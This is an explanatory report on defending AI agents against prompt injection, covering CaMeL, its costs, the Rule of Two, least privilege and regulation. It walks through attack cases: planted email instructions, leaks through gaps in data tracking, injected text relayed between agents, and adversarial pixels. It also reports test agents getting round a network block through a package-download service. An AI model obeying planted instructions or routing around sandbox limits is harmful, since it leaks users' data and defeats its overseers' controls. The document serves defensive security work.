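In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system to deal with both planted instructions and false data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his 2023 proposal to split an assistant between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives emails, web pages or other outside text. The reader processes that text and has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

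Suppose a user asks her assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email she received and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker wrote that email. In it, he instructs the assistant to forward him the whole inbox, and he gives his own address as Bob's.

| Step | What happens | What the attacker's email can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planner turns the request into a short program: fetch the email, extract an address, send the reminder | Nothing, because the planner never sees the email |
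| Fetch | The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as outside text | Nothing |
| Extract | The reader looks for Bob's address, and the interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address | Which address the reader returns |
| Send | The interpreter sees that the address came from outside text and applies the policy for sending mail | Nothing, but the user may have to approve the address |

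The instruction to forward the inbox fails because the reader can't forward anything and the program has no command for it. The false address is more dangerous. In Willison's original design, the assistant would have sent the reminder to the attacker, because the split protected the choice of steps but not the data passed between them. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw and added the labels to fix it.

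According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending CaMeL, each value carries a label that records the value's sources and who may read it. Every tool has a policy, a short piece of code that uses these labels to allow or refuse a call. A policy can therefore also stop a confidential file from being sent to a genuine address whose owner has no right to read it.

If the address belongs to one of the user's trusted contacts, CaMeL sends the reminder without asking. Otherwise she has to check the address and decide whether to send the reminder, so her attention is the last safeguard against the false address.

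### Fewer finished tasks

CaMeL makes an agent less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that an agent using CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in an early test on AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. With CaMeL, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini completed fell from 77.2% to 52.6%, a drop of about a third.

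CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a system where one agent hands out professional tasks to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Much of the loss comes from CaMeL's planner having to write its program before it sees any tool output, which means it needs a description of every tool's output in advance. An ordinary agent can open a file, notice that the dates are in an unexpected format and adjust. Some requests don't suit CaMeL at all. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The user hasn't named the actions, so the web page would have to choose them, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

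The figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues also don't capture CaMeL's full effect on legitimate work, because they switched off its policies. Their agents had a protected plan but no check like the one on Bob's address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching the policies on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why tracking data tends to block legitimate work. When a model combines several sources, nobody can tell which of them influenced which part of its output, so the software has to give the output the labels of all of them. After a few steps, nearly everything may count as both secret and untrusted.

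Garby and colleagues then built an agent and proved its tracking rules sound in Lean, a proof-checking language. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So part of the loss may come from how CaMeL works rather than from the general idea, although AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks.

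Running two models also takes time and money. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the version with the strongest checks had a token cost 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

How much a company gains from CaMeL depends on its model. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but almost all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without it. The tests used fixed attacks, though, and attackers who adapt have hijacked models that looked robust in earlier tests. CaMeL's advantage over a well-trained model is that its planner never reads the attacker's text, so no wording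 can mislead it.

### Attacks that get past CaMeL

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, a limitation noted in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences. CaMeL would not have helped against the Nx malware, which started its victims' coding assistants and prompted them as if it were the user. The planner would have turned the malware's prompt into a program and run it, unless a policy forbade one of the steps.

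An attacker can also target the person who reads the agent's answer. If a user asks for a summary of a document, the model reading it may copy a planted sentence into the summary, such as a request to forward the file to an outside address. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks what goes into its tools but not what it shows to people. They recommend also checking the finished answer, which would bring back the kind of fallible filter that CaMeL was meant to replace.

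Secrets can also leak through gaps in the tracking. A program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who can count the visits. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret condition makes the program change it, but not when the condition makes the program leave it alone. A program can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit by leaving a variable unchanged and then sending an email that depends on it. Each run leaks only one yes-or-no answer, but CaMeL's software retries failed programs, so an attacker could extract a longer secret piece by piece. These leaks are much harder to exploit than an ordinary planted instruction, because an outsider can't write the planner's program and would need a task whose plan happened to have the right form.

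A more practical weakness appears when protected agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2, and asked the first to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. It got the data from the second agent, whose database contained a planted instruction, and included the summary in its request to the third, which handled messages. The third agent's planner treated the entire request as its user's words, so the agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

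The team's remedy was to send outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. None of the test's attacks then succeeded, but the share of tasks that agents completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points. Companies that use CaMeL would need to rebuild the connections between their agents as well as each agent.

Agents that operate a screen have a further problem, because the picture they need to look at can contain the attack. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, changes to an image's pixels got past even the strongest checks. An advertiser could use such changes to steer agents to its own product pages.

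### Simpler rules and what they cost

Few companies will rebuild their agents around CaMeL, but they can apply parts of the same idea. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by 11 researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, collects methods for doing this (described in Willison, 2025). Each method makes an agent safer by preventing it from taking on arbitrary tasks.

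The oldest rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real agents and finds excessive permissions in at least six. An agent's permissions are hard to set in advance because its job changes with each request, whereas an Android app does one thing, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. A short list of permitted commands can also allow more than its author intended. Claude Code used to ask before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one that checks whether another machine is online. A planted instruction could make Claude Code put a secret key into the name of the machine to check, and looking up that name sent the key to the attacker.

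An agent can also use its permissions for a purpose nobody approved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this supplier, and the price is within its limit, but nobody has authorised it to renew a contract. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for such a step.

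The same guide advises companies not to give agents passwords or long-lived keys. An agent should instead receive a credential that works for one task and one service and soon expires. The credential is useless to anyone who steals it after it expires, whereas most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked days later. The company has to run a system that issues these credentials, and the services it uses have to accept them. Expiry doesn't help while the task is running. The Mini Shai Hulud malware used temporary GitHub tokens to alter code during the builds they were issued for.

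Human approval is easy to add, but Willison warns that people who have to approve action after action end up saying yes to everything, a problem known as approval fatigue. He points out that even the well-known security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Some users turn approval off altogether, as Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" mode allows. To save people's attention for riskier actions, Tallam and Miller would require no approval before the agent reads public data, a quick confirmation before it moves the user's own files, and a stricter check before it sends email or money. Someone still has to sort every tool into the right group. Approval before sending also can't undo what the agent has already read, and an attacker may find another way to extract that information.

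Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or some other reliable check. Property C makes the rule broader than the trifecta because it includes deleting or altering things as well as sending data out.

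Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages a mailbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, remove B by keeping it away from real mail, or restrict C by having the user approve every message to a stranger. The first assistant can't read messages from new customers, and the second is useful only for testing. The third is the most useful, but it again depends on the user paying attention. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule doesn't suit agents that work unsupervised.

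Memory creates a gap in the rule, because Meta counts properties per session and assumes a new session starts clean. An agent might read a stranger's email today and save a false note, then act on the note tomorrow in a session with no outside text. Each session has only two of the properties, but together they have all three. A developer can close the gap by treating saved notes as untrustworthy input, but then an agent with a memory always has property A.

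### Advice and binding rules

The documents that recommend these defences are advisory. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Its older list for language models ranks prompt injection first. Companies can adopt these lists or write them into contracts, but OWASP can't enforce them. OpenAI's guide cites the new list and suggests testing for eight kinds of failure, including poisoned memory, stolen or excessive authority, and tampering with the logs of an agent's actions.

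The US government has mostly been gathering opinions. On 8 January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, planned listening sessions on what keeps industries such as finance from adopting AI. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists the initiative's aims as taking part in international standards work, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity.

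NIST published an analysis of the replies in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on how to adapt them, help companies share information and promote standards. Neither the request nor the analysis is binding.

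David C's advice follows an AI security specification from ETSI, a European standards body. The specification is also voluntary. A proposed internet standard for how agents prove their identity is at an earlier stage, and OpenAI's guide describes it as an individual draft. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the rules behind the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic apply to providers of general-purpose models, not to a firm that connects an assistant to its mailboxes.

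### One restriction for each attack

A single restriction would have broken each of the three best-documented attack chains:

- EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never put email from outsiders and internal documents into the same model input.
- The attacker could not have stolen Nx's publishing token in the way he did if the check on pull-request titles had run with read-only permission.
- The planted issue title could not have got an intruder into Cline's release system if the sorting agent had had no command line.

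None of these restrictions requires a model that is harder to fool, and the one for Nx doesn't involve a model at all. They are also much easier to identify after an attack than before one, because in both the Nx and Cline attacks the publishing credentials were in a different automated job from the one the attacker entered through.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to find every way around a restriction when agents are looking for one. OpenAI had blocked its test agents from connecting directly to the internet but let them download software packages through a shared service. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got that service to make other internet requests for them. The paper treats this as a badly built barrier rather than proof that barriers fail. It argues that engineers can inspect a written policy and tighten it without undoing earlier restrictions,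 which nobody can do with a model's training. That is a good reason to prefer written policies, but it doesn't show that engineers will find the gaps before a more capable agent does.

### When the attacker owns the agent

All of these defences depend on the agent's owner wanting to restrict it. An attacker who runs his own agent sets its permissions and can give it every tool he has. Human approval didn't stop the espionage campaign run with Claude Code, because the spies themselves gave the approval before each break-in. Meta says its rule doesn't address the help that agents give attackers.

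The company that supplies the model can monitor how each account uses it. Anthropic stopped the espionage campaign this way, though only after several break-ins. Monitoring works less well against attackers who use stolen keys, and not at all against those who run an open model themselves.

Suppliers can also limit who can use their most capable models, or require proof of identity before a model will help with hacking. These restrictions can shut out defenders too, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own breach. Advance approval helps only organisations that apply before they need access.

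Organisations under attack can still protect themselves by restricting their own systems, because an intruder's agent is limited to the access it finds. Narrower permissions would have slowed or blocked the cloud takeover that followed the Nx attack, and they stopped the backdoor attempt that Unit 42 investigated.

Installing security patches quickly matters more now that agents can work out an attack from a software update. But installing every new release immediately is also risky. The malicious versions of Nx, Cline and Nx Console were each available for less than a day, and victims got them by updating promptly. A company can reduce both risks by installing patches for known flaws immediately and waiting a day or two before installing other releases.
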